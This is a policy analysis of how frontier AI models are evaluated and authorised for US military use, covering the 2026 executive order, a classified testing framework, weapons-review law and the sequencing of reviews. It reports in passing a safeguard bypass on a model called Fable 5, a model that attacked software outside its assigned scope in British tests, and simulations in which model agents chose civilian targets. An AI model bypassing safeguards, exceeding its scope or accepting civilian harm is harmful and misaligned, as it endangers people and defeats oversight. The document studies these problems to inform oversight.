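| 3(a) | A classified process measures models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director determines which models count as a "covered frontier model" |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets that designation |
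| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government work together to select the partners who get early access |
| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models |

Because the benchmark is classified, a company cannot work out for itself whether its next model will qualify. It can ask officials, who may share their assessments, but it has no public standard it could use to dispute them.

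The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which usually happens before a public launch. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* therefore expects the delay before public release to be longer in practice. The order also sets no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use their influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* connects his warning to the Department's treatment of Anthropic.

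The president may have had little choice about clause 3(c), though it looks like a concession to industry. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme without a statute behind it. The order's general provisions create no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use the order to hold officials to the 30 days. No clause sets out what should happen if the tests reveal a serious danger.

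### The framework after August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

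Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without defining either, and excludes open models. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

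Companies have found the secret framework difficult to work with. According to Axios, those at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the final text, so they have been relying on memory. A month later, Axios's sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. One described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Semafor reports that firms that missed the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. Nobody outside can judge the quality of its reviews while it remains secret.

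### What follows a bad result

The government took its most drastic action against a released model before the framework existed, and without prompting from its own evaluators. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to perform cyber tasks it should have refused. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

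Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of pleading with the company. Fable 5 returned after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, in exchange for its return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

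OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got what Axios called a green light for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the voluntary scheme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. "Licensing" may be a little strong for a request that OpenAI accepted, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its flagship product for nearly three weeks will hesitate to refuse one.

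The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend a model, and that they send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. These rules would make an emergency decision easier to contest. They would also give evaluators a clearer role, since the export bureau could act only on a written finding by CAISI. But the article acknowledges that a company may disclose less if its own disclosures can lead to a ban.

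### Cyber capability and military fitness

The executive order's benchmark measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Like the developers' frameworks, the order sets no threshold for military tasks, so a model could enter a targeting workflow without going through the review. A commander can therefore learn very little about whether to use a model from its designation as a covered frontier model.

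The framework excludes open models, so the Department could field one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on a classified network without any review under it. For a closed model, findings about its cyber skills should still apply to a later military version, but findings about which requests it refuses may not.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would make testing mandatory and extend it beyond cyber threats to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These tests would not show whether a model is reliable enough for a particular mission, which remains a matter for military authorisation.

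### Evaluator and user under one secretary

The NSA director reports to the defense secretary, who also oversees the forces that will use the models. Clause 3(a) involves the Department further by telling the director to consult "other representatives of the Department of War" where appropriate before designating a model. NSA staff may hesitate to report a flaw that would delay a model the Department is impatient for, and they may come under pressure to find one if the Department is in a dispute with the supplier. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

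There are still good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows how foreign hackers work and has staff with the necessary clearances. Gottheimer, whose bill would assign the reviews to the NSA, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. This is a strong argument for government testing but a weaker one for putting the NSA in charge, because CAISI can also test models in classified environments.

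Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, told Nolan (2026) that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Atlantic Council article likewise proposes making CAISI the lead evaluator, arguing that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than a classified process. This would separate the evaluator from the military user but would not free it from political pressure. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the bureau that shut down Fable 5, and CAISI's reported link to the White House could also compromise its independence.

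The British arrangement is worth copying in part. AISI is outside the Ministry of Defence, but the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped it review the security design of Zero Energy. AISI then published the results with a long list of their limits. In the United States, the NSA could supply threat information and difficult test cases to a civilian evaluator, which would interpret the results and publish at least a summary. A public summary would make it riskier for anyone to tone down a finding.

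Private auditors are a weaker substitute for government evaluation because, although they are outside the chain of command, they have an interest in keeping the companies that hire them as clients. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the September White House accord on internal controls have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

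### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The length of the review was one of the most contested points in the executive order. A draft published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some AI companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement in May, telling reporters that he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China, CyberScoop reported. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the 30-day version he signed as a response to industry complaints.

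AISI's experience with Zero Energy gives a rough idea of what each period would allow. The institute spent five months building the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so even 90 days would have been too short. Once it was built, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at the slower pace would take about three weeks one after another, but only a few days in parallel. An evaluator that prepares its tests between releases can therefore learn a lot in two weeks.

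Fourteen days leave little time to investigate an unexpected result. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. When one did, the institute knew that the model was better than expected but could not tell how much better, and it believes that the results understate what the models can do. Measuring their full ability would take a harder test or a larger computing budget, and time to check the transcripts for cheating. Thirty days leave some time for this work and for the developer to respond.

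A 90-day review would have given the NSA and CISA a substantial period to look for weaknesses, as PPC Land noted of the draft, and perhaps time to adapt a test to an unfamiliar model. But a three-month hold on closed models alone would use up roughly half of their lead over open models in cyber abilities, since AISI found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It would also delay the trusted partners who are meant to use the new model to repair their systems, because the review comes before they get access.

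Thirty days is the best default of the three for public release, as long as the tests already exist. An extension should depend on a specific unresolved finding. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would allow another 30 days. It also covers what happens if the government misses its deadline, a case that needs its own rule.

A military user does not have to follow the same timetable. The Department can keep a model off a classified network for 90 days after its public launch without affecting the developer's other customers. Whether it can wait that long depends on what it is using in the meantime. Replacing an adequate summarising tool is rarely urgent, but a unit whose networks are being attacked with a newer model may have good reason to accept a shorter review.

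## Military authorisation: approving a particular use

Military authorisation is the decision to allow a military unit to use a frontier model for a particular purpose. A model can pass its developer's tests and a government evaluation before anyone has made that decision. The official who authorises a use needs to know the task, the data, who will rely on the answers and what harm a wrong answer could do.

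### From a defined use to rules for operators

The office that wants the tool first writes down what the model will do, which data and software it can reach, who will read its output and what they may do next. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats the ethical principles for AI that the Department adopted in 2020. These say that every AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. This requirement is hard to apply to a frontier model because users can type almost anything, so the limits have to come from the software around the model and the instructions that staff receive.

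A narrow use is much easier to approve. In October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI tools that help decide how secret a document should be. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, he put the Air Force secretary in charge, allowed 180 days for a limited version, and made wider adoption depend on the pilot meeting its goals. Experts can compare the tool's decisions with their own and find out fairly soon whether it works.

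Security approval, formally called an authorisation to operate, then lets the model run on a particular network. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the NSA director oversees cybersecurity for national security systems, including classified networks, as "National Manager". Security reviewers look for ways an intruder could reach the data or the system, so their approval is not evidence that the model's answers are right.

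Operational testing should provide that evidence. In these tests, the people who will use the system work with it in realistic conditions while someone playing an enemy tries to deceive it. When a model advises people, the most useful comparison is between a staff that has the model and a similar staff that does not, because people may accept a wrong answer they would not have produced themselves.

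The Department's testing has known weaknesses. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no specific processes in the Department's engineering policies for applying leading practices to weapons testing. In the GAO's later survey of ten AI projects, officials on six had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. Testing is meant to find risks, so these findings are less worrying than the understaffing of the Department's Responsible AI Division, which had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

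A lawyer then reviews whether the use is lawful, and a named official approves or rejects it. Operators need training, a way to switch the system off, and instructions on when to distrust it. They also need to keep records. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since September 8, 2026, teams that use AI to write military software must record which models and versions they used, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. An officer who asks a model for targets should keep at least as good a record, because otherwise an investigator may never find out which version proposed a strike.

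### ChatGPT for paperwork and a model for targets

ChatGPT's use on GenAI.mil is a good example of one that needs only light approval. On August 31, 2026, the Department added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which had started with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok had both cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. Vincent reports that officials had said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join. ChatGPT and Grok took more than eight months, and the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions kept Claude off the platform.

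A broad approval makes sense for this kind of work. If ChatGPT gets a date wrong in a travel claim, the traveller or a clerk can correct it, and a legal review of every new task would waste the lawyers' time. But the approval should not cover other kinds of use, and office work can turn into intelligence analysis when users build custom versions of ChatGPT for tasks they repeat. The ban on secret data at level 5 presumably prevents most such changes, but the security approval alone would not do so on a classified network.

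A model that proposes targets would have to meet more requirements at every step. The right-hand column below combines existing US rules for weapons with what the task seems to require.

| Step | Drafting and travel forms | Proposing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the use | A class of tasks, open to all staff | A type of target, an area, the data sources, and the model's part in the decision |
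| Security approval | Level 5 | Level 6 or higher, for secret data |
| Operational testing | A pilot in which users report errors | Trials with targeting staff and a deceptive opponent, compared with staff who have no model |
| Legal review | Mainly privacy, records and procurement law | The law of war, especially the duties to spare civilians and to verify targets |
| Approval | The head of the office that runs the platform | A commander with authority over the strikes, or senior officials if the system engages targets by itself |
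| Rules for operators | Check the text before sending it | Check each target against independent information, log the model's output, and stop when set conditions arise |

The same accuracy can be good enough for one use and unacceptable for another. A drafting aid that is right 95% of the time saves a lot of work. A model that proposes 200 targets with the same accuracy will get about ten wrong. Testers need to know whether those ten are empty fields or occupied houses, and how many of them an officer would catch in the time available.

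### Article 36 and the "means or method of warfare"

Most states have a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers acquisition and adoption, so a state that buys a commercial product has the same obligation as one that builds its own.

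Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, China and Russia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India and Israel have not joined. The article does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and states do not have to publish the result.

The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules rather than Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Department intends to buy or modify. The review covers all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The most sensitive systems get a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. These requirements are close in substance to Article 36. The main difference is that the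 Department can rewrite its own directives, while changing the treaty requires the agreement of other parties.

The Department has already moved to speed up legal review, at least for defences against drones. In a memorandum of September 28, 2026, Hegseth said that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, would avoid extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be plenty for a familiar type of jammer. The memorandum does not cover language models, but it shows that the amount of review a system receives can depend heavily on whether officials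 call it a weapon.

A general-purpose model that advises on targets is difficult to classify in this way. The protocol does not define "means" or "method". Lawyers usually take means to be weapons and the equipment for using them, and methods to be the ways a force conducts hostilities.

One can reasonably argue that an advisory model is neither. It produces text, which cannot injure anyone, and a commander can ignore it. Armies have long planned attacks with maps, radios and databases, and they do not put spreadsheets through weapons reviews. If every tool that influences an attack counted, lawyers would have to review office software and might give less attention to real weapons.

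The opposing argument is based on how officers use the advice. Suppose a model searches the surveillance data and lists 80 targets, and an officer has half a minute for each. The officer can reject an obvious mistake but cannot repeat the search, so the model's errors will largely determine which people are attacked. A force that works this way has adopted a new way of choosing targets, which comes close to the ordinary meaning of a method of warfare.

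The second view is more persuasive for models that nominate targets, if the review covers the whole workflow: the model, its data, the screen the officer sees and the time the officer has. A model that schedules aircraft maintenance would not need this review. A state that rejects this view must still verify its targets under the law of war, but that duty applies to each attack separately, and an officer in the middle of an operation has no time to find out how often the model is wrong.

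### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was written for weapon systems. The current version took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing one from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

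The directive bans neither kind. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the earlier version, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the Department's policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

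Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system needs a second round of approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

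At the first review, the officials check that the system is designed to keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop and ask the operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they want test results from realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the system in service. If a later version's algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the whole review starts again. For frontier models, that rule could mean a new review several times a year.

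Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the three signatures, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. Both still need testing and a legal review.

Decision-support software may fall outside the directive, because the directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An official could plausibly put a language model that sends an officer a ranked list of targets in that category, because the model does not fire a weapon. The official could also treat the model as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, since the definition of such weapons includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. The testing and legal requirements would then apply. Under either reading, the model does not need the senior review as long as an operator selects the targets.

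Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon therefore depends largely on where officials draw its boundary. A model in a command centre might pick targets from drone footage and send the coordinates to missiles, with no officer in between. Although the model alone is software and each missile alone is an ordinary guided munition, together they select and engage targets without an operator, which fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. It would be sensible to review the combination, and to review it again if anyone removes any step at which an officer approves targets. Under the directive, combatant commanders already need specific approval to modify a system so that it operates outside the exemptions.

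Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders fit in the Department's categories. It also argues that AI already advises on or automates steps before and after a weapon fires, as the war in Iran illustrates. A policy that focuses first on the weapon can miss those steps.

Directive 3000.09 has a clearer gap in cyber operations, since it expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An offensive cyber unit could therefore use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that attacked software outside its assigned scope in British tests, as an agent without any review under the directive. Other rules may apply, but the public cannot easily tell which. The directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this when it called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

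The directive may change soon or may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Department on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether the Department met it.

### The strategy of January 9, 2026

The Department's rules on autonomy predate its current push for speed. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Department issued three coordinated memoranda on January 9, 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech on the same agenda three days later. In the AI strategy memorandum, addressed to senior leaders and combatant commanders, Hegseth ordered the force to become "AI-first" and set deadlines for much of the work (Department of War, 2026).

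| Time allowed | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering |
| 30 days | Military departments, combatant commands and agencies each pick at least three projects to follow the seven lead projects |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The AI office and its suppliers should be able to deploy the newest models, and this becomes a primary criterion for purchases |
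| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days, or July 8, 2026 | Officials put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services |
| Six months | The lead projects give their first demonstrations with users |

Hegseth's main reason was competition. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argued that the Department could not work with models "months or years old" while commercial ones were improving so fast. He also wanted to exploit American advantages in computing, private capital and data from two decades of operations. He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

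His explanation of the "any lawful use" clause is much shorter. In a passage on responsible AI, he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The same passage contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and rejects models with ideological tuning. He does not discuss lawful uses in which a model performs badly. Because the clause removes a supplier's contractual limits, the Department's own testing and approval would have to catch those cases.

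The same memorandum could weaken those checks. Hegseth listed areas with "blockers" to eliminate, including authorisations to operate and test, evaluation and certification. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, and the memorandum does not exempt it. But the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive its senior review, so a waiver by the board would at least be open to dispute.

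The arrangement also gives one official two jobs that can conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for removing barriers and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The head of the AI office, which supports the Maven targeting platform and became the Super Intelligence Office in November, also reports to him, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Michael may well take both duties seriously, but Hegseth demanded monthly reports that rank projects by speed and impact and did not ask for a comparable ranking of errors.

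Hegseth's argument for speed has some force, because an older model may make more mistakes than its successor, so a slow approval can also lead to deaths. But the 30-day target suits some uses better than others. One of the seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Thirty days is a short time to learn how a new model behaves in that role, even with tests prepared in advance.

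The 30-day target is easier to defend if "deployed" means available on the network. The Department could then offer a new model for office work and testing within that time, and keep the older version for targeting until the new one has passed its tests. This would mean paying to run two versions for a while, which is not unusual for a large organisation.

In NSPM-11, Trump calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay", but he also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. He gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for that testing. The order to field new models within 30 days came almost nine months before those methods were due. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed NSPM-11 as modernising defence institutions, while EPIC's *White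 House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complained that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Congress has mainly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 orders a team within the Department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. These provisions help legislators monitor the Department, but they do not require a model to pass a test before a commander uses it.

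A Senate proposal for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth has separately ordered preparations for a similar command by October 2027. Testers inside such a command would understand the systems well, but they would answer to the commander who wants to field them, which is a good reason to keep the Department's existing director of operational testing involved.

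### Experiments with models that choose targets

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when making military decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models acted as agents for rival nations and chose from a fixed list of actions over many turns. Drinkall set the simulations in three regions to check for regional bias.

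He measured how often a model chose civilian targets, how often it chose "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military, and how much civilian harm it accepted. He measured harm with the simulated non-combatant casualty value, a score adapted from military doctrine. The scores come from values he assigned to the simulated actions, so they can help compare models but can't predict deaths in a real campaign.

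In simulated crises, all three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the legal rule that a force must distinguish between civilian and military targets. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. Its mean harm score was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. A force that picks a model for its price or speed may unknowingly accept a higher risk to civilians.

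The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on. The mean score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test made up of separate, single questions would not detect this increase.

These results do not establish how a model would behave in a real command post. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Those versions might have better instructions or, like Claude Gov, refuse less often. The models he tested are also older than those the Department was adding in 2026. If he divided the 90 runs evenly, each model had only ten runs in each region, too few for firm conclusions about regional differences. His agents chose actions themselves, whereas an officer advised by a model might reject its proposal to bomb a civilian site.

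An officer's presence is a weaker safeguard if the proposals get worse gradually. Someone who has approved sensible targets all morning may pay less attention by the afternoon, when the model's tolerance for civilian harm has risen. The benchmark could not authorise a use by itself, but it would be a way to reject a poor candidate with little effort before a full trial. The trial should last as long as the operations in which officers will rely on the model, with the same officers checking its proposals throughout.

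## Which review should come first

A trial in which targeting staff work with a model for weeks costs far more than a laboratory test, so a force has good reason to run it only on models that have already passed cheaper reviews. The order of the reviews also affects how long a unit waits for a model and how much the parties have invested by the time a reviewer rejects it. Its effect on safety is less obvious, because a dangerous use has to get past all three reviewers whoever goes first.

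### Four possible orders

The developer can review the model first, followed by the government evaluator and then the military. If the developer shares its record of failures and the evaluator shares its results, the commander can consider both before deciding. Any of the three can block the model's use. If the developer refuses, it has spent money only on its own tests, and even if the commander refuses, no unit depends on the model yet. The main weakness of this sequence is that the developer and the evaluator may test the model without knowing what the military wants it for.

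If the evaluator goes first, the state forms its own view of a model before it hears the developer's. That helps when officials distrust the developer, but the evaluator has to search for failures without the developer's guidance. If the developer then refuses to allow military use, the state has paid for an evaluation it didn't need, though no armed force has built anything on the model. The evaluator also needs access to the model, which requires the developer's cooperation if the model is closed and unreleased.

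All three reviews can also start on the same day. This is the fastest arrangement, and each reviewer keeps its veto. But the reviewers don't learn from each other's results unless they share them during the tests, and one refusal wastes the work of the other two. By then the military will also have prepared data, software and staff for its trials. The reviewers may also test different versions of the model, because the developer can change it in response to its own tests.

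The military can also authorise use first and treat the developer's review and the government's evaluation as advice. Only the military can then stop the use, and the other findings arrive after it has trained its staff and built the model into its work, perhaps after operations have begun. An "any lawful use" clause puts the developer in roughly this position, because it can decline to sell but has no say over lawful uses afterwards.

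Claude's history does not fit any of these orders neatly. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company with frontier models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says the Department had used Claude under a government usage policy for six months before it insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025.

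Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, has said he was alarmed when he read the restrictions in AI contracts from the Biden years. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America were already using the models. He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Department's classified systems at the time. Setting a limit early saves little trouble if the officials who object to it read it only after their commands depend on the model.

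### An invented example

Some invented numbers help to separate the effects of review order. Suppose a military proposes 100 uses of frontier models, 10 of which have a serious defect. The developer catches 60% of the defective uses, and the evaluator and the military authority each catch 50%. Each of the three also wrongly refuses 5% of the sound uses.

If every reviewer has a veto and their errors are independent, the developer lets through 4 of the 10 defective uses, the evaluator 2 of those 4, and the military 1 of those 2. All three approve about 77 of the 90 sound uses (90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The order of the reviews doesn't affect these final numbers, because the rates can be multiplied in any order.

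The order of review changes the total cost. Suppose reviewing one use costs the developer 1 unit, the evaluator 2 and the military 10. If the developer goes first, it reviews all 100 uses for 100 units. The evaluator then reviews the remaining 89.5 for 179 units, and the military reviews the remaining 83.2 for 832, for a total of about 1,111. Reversing the order raises the total to about 1,265, because the most expensive reviewer examines every proposal, including those a cheaper one would have rejected.

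The times in the table assume that the developer and the evaluator each take 30 days and the military takes 60. In the last row, the military goes ahead whatever the developer and the evaluator find.

| Order | Cost | Days before use can begin | Defective uses approved | Sound uses approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, evaluator, military | 1,111 | 120 | 1 | 77 |
| Evaluator, developer, military | 1,123 | 120 | 1 | 77 |
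| Developer and evaluator together, then military | 1,132 | 90 | 1 | 77 |
| All three at once | 1,300 | 60 | 1 | 77 |
| Military, evaluator, developer, all with vetoes | 1,265 | 120 | 1 | 77 |
| Military first, with the others advisory and ignored | 1,272 | 60 | 5 | 86 |

The order of the two cheaper reviews hardly matters, since the total costs differ by about 1%. Most of the saving comes from leaving the military trial until last. The example probably understates that saving, because it includes the cost of a separate developer review for each use. In practice a developer mostly tests a model once, and if it finds the model unfit for any military work, the force avoids every trial it would have run on that model.

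The last row also shows that three vetoes stop 4 more defective uses than a military review alone, but block about 8 more sound ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for target proposals but not for travel forms.

### When the order affects safety

The example optimistically assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewers who use similar tests will tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the developer goes first, and the evaluator and the military each catch only 20% of the defects that reach them. Then 4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.6, defective uses get through instead of 1. But the same defects would get through in any order, as long as each reviewer's verdict does not depend on its position.

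Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that after deployment, ministries and allies that share vendors and model families may suffer the same failures. They also point out that test questions can leak into a model's training data. Every reviewer who relied on those questions would then get the same false reassurance. The remedy is for the evaluator and the military to write some of their own tests, which they would need to do even if they reviewed the model before the developer did.

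The order affects safety when one reviewer's findings change how another works. If the developer explains where its model has failed, the evaluator can look for worse versions of the same failure, and the military can build its trials around it. If this raised the later reviewers' catch rates from 50% to 70%, the number of defective uses that get through would fall from 1 to 0.36. The developer usually has the most information to share, which is a better reason for it to go first than the small saving in cost.

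Sharing can also do harm, because an evaluator who hears that the developer has passed a model may search less thoroughly for failures. It would be sensible for the developer to hand over its test methods and list of failures at the start, but withhold its overall verdict until the evaluator has reached one.

Pozniak and Sania observe that states have strategic reasons to hide how they use and test AI, while vendors have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures. The Senate bill on large AI contractors, S. 5601, would require some disclosure. It covers companies that have at least $100 million in Department AI contracts and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

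According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, these companies would describe their security measures with every bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The bill's 72-hour deadline covers anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The duties mostly concern spying, theft and tampering, so a developer that found its model unreliable at identifying targets might not have to report it. The bill had only reached committee by October 2026.

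The order also matters because officials may not act on a refusal that comes late. Suppose the military goes first, and officials heed only half of the refusals that the evaluator and the developer then issue, because acting on the rest would be too expensive. Five defective uses pass the military review, and about 2.6 of them stay in service (5 × 0.75 × 0.7), even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

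The break with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is for the Department to change vendors. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology on February 27, 2026, and Vincent reports that Michael expected the Department to finish moving its classified work at the end of September, seven months later. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes that the Department kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating the company a supply chain risk, which suggests that some officials still wanted its models. Pozniak and Sania expect this kind of dependence to deepen as governments build data pipelines around one vendor.

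Integration therefore gives both sides leverage. If a developer refuses before integration, it loses a sale and the buyer loses one candidate model. After integration, the developer can disrupt operations by withholding new versions, and the state can threaten a large part of the developer's business. Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake. He was mainly worried about being stuck with a model that fell behind, but having several models also makes it easier to accept a developer's late refusal, because the military can switch to another.

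### How long the models stay current

In the example, the three reviews take 120 days when done one after another. Running the first two together cuts this to 90 days and raises the total cost by only about 2%. Running all three together cuts it to 60 days, but the total cost is 17% higher than when they are done in sequence with the developer first.

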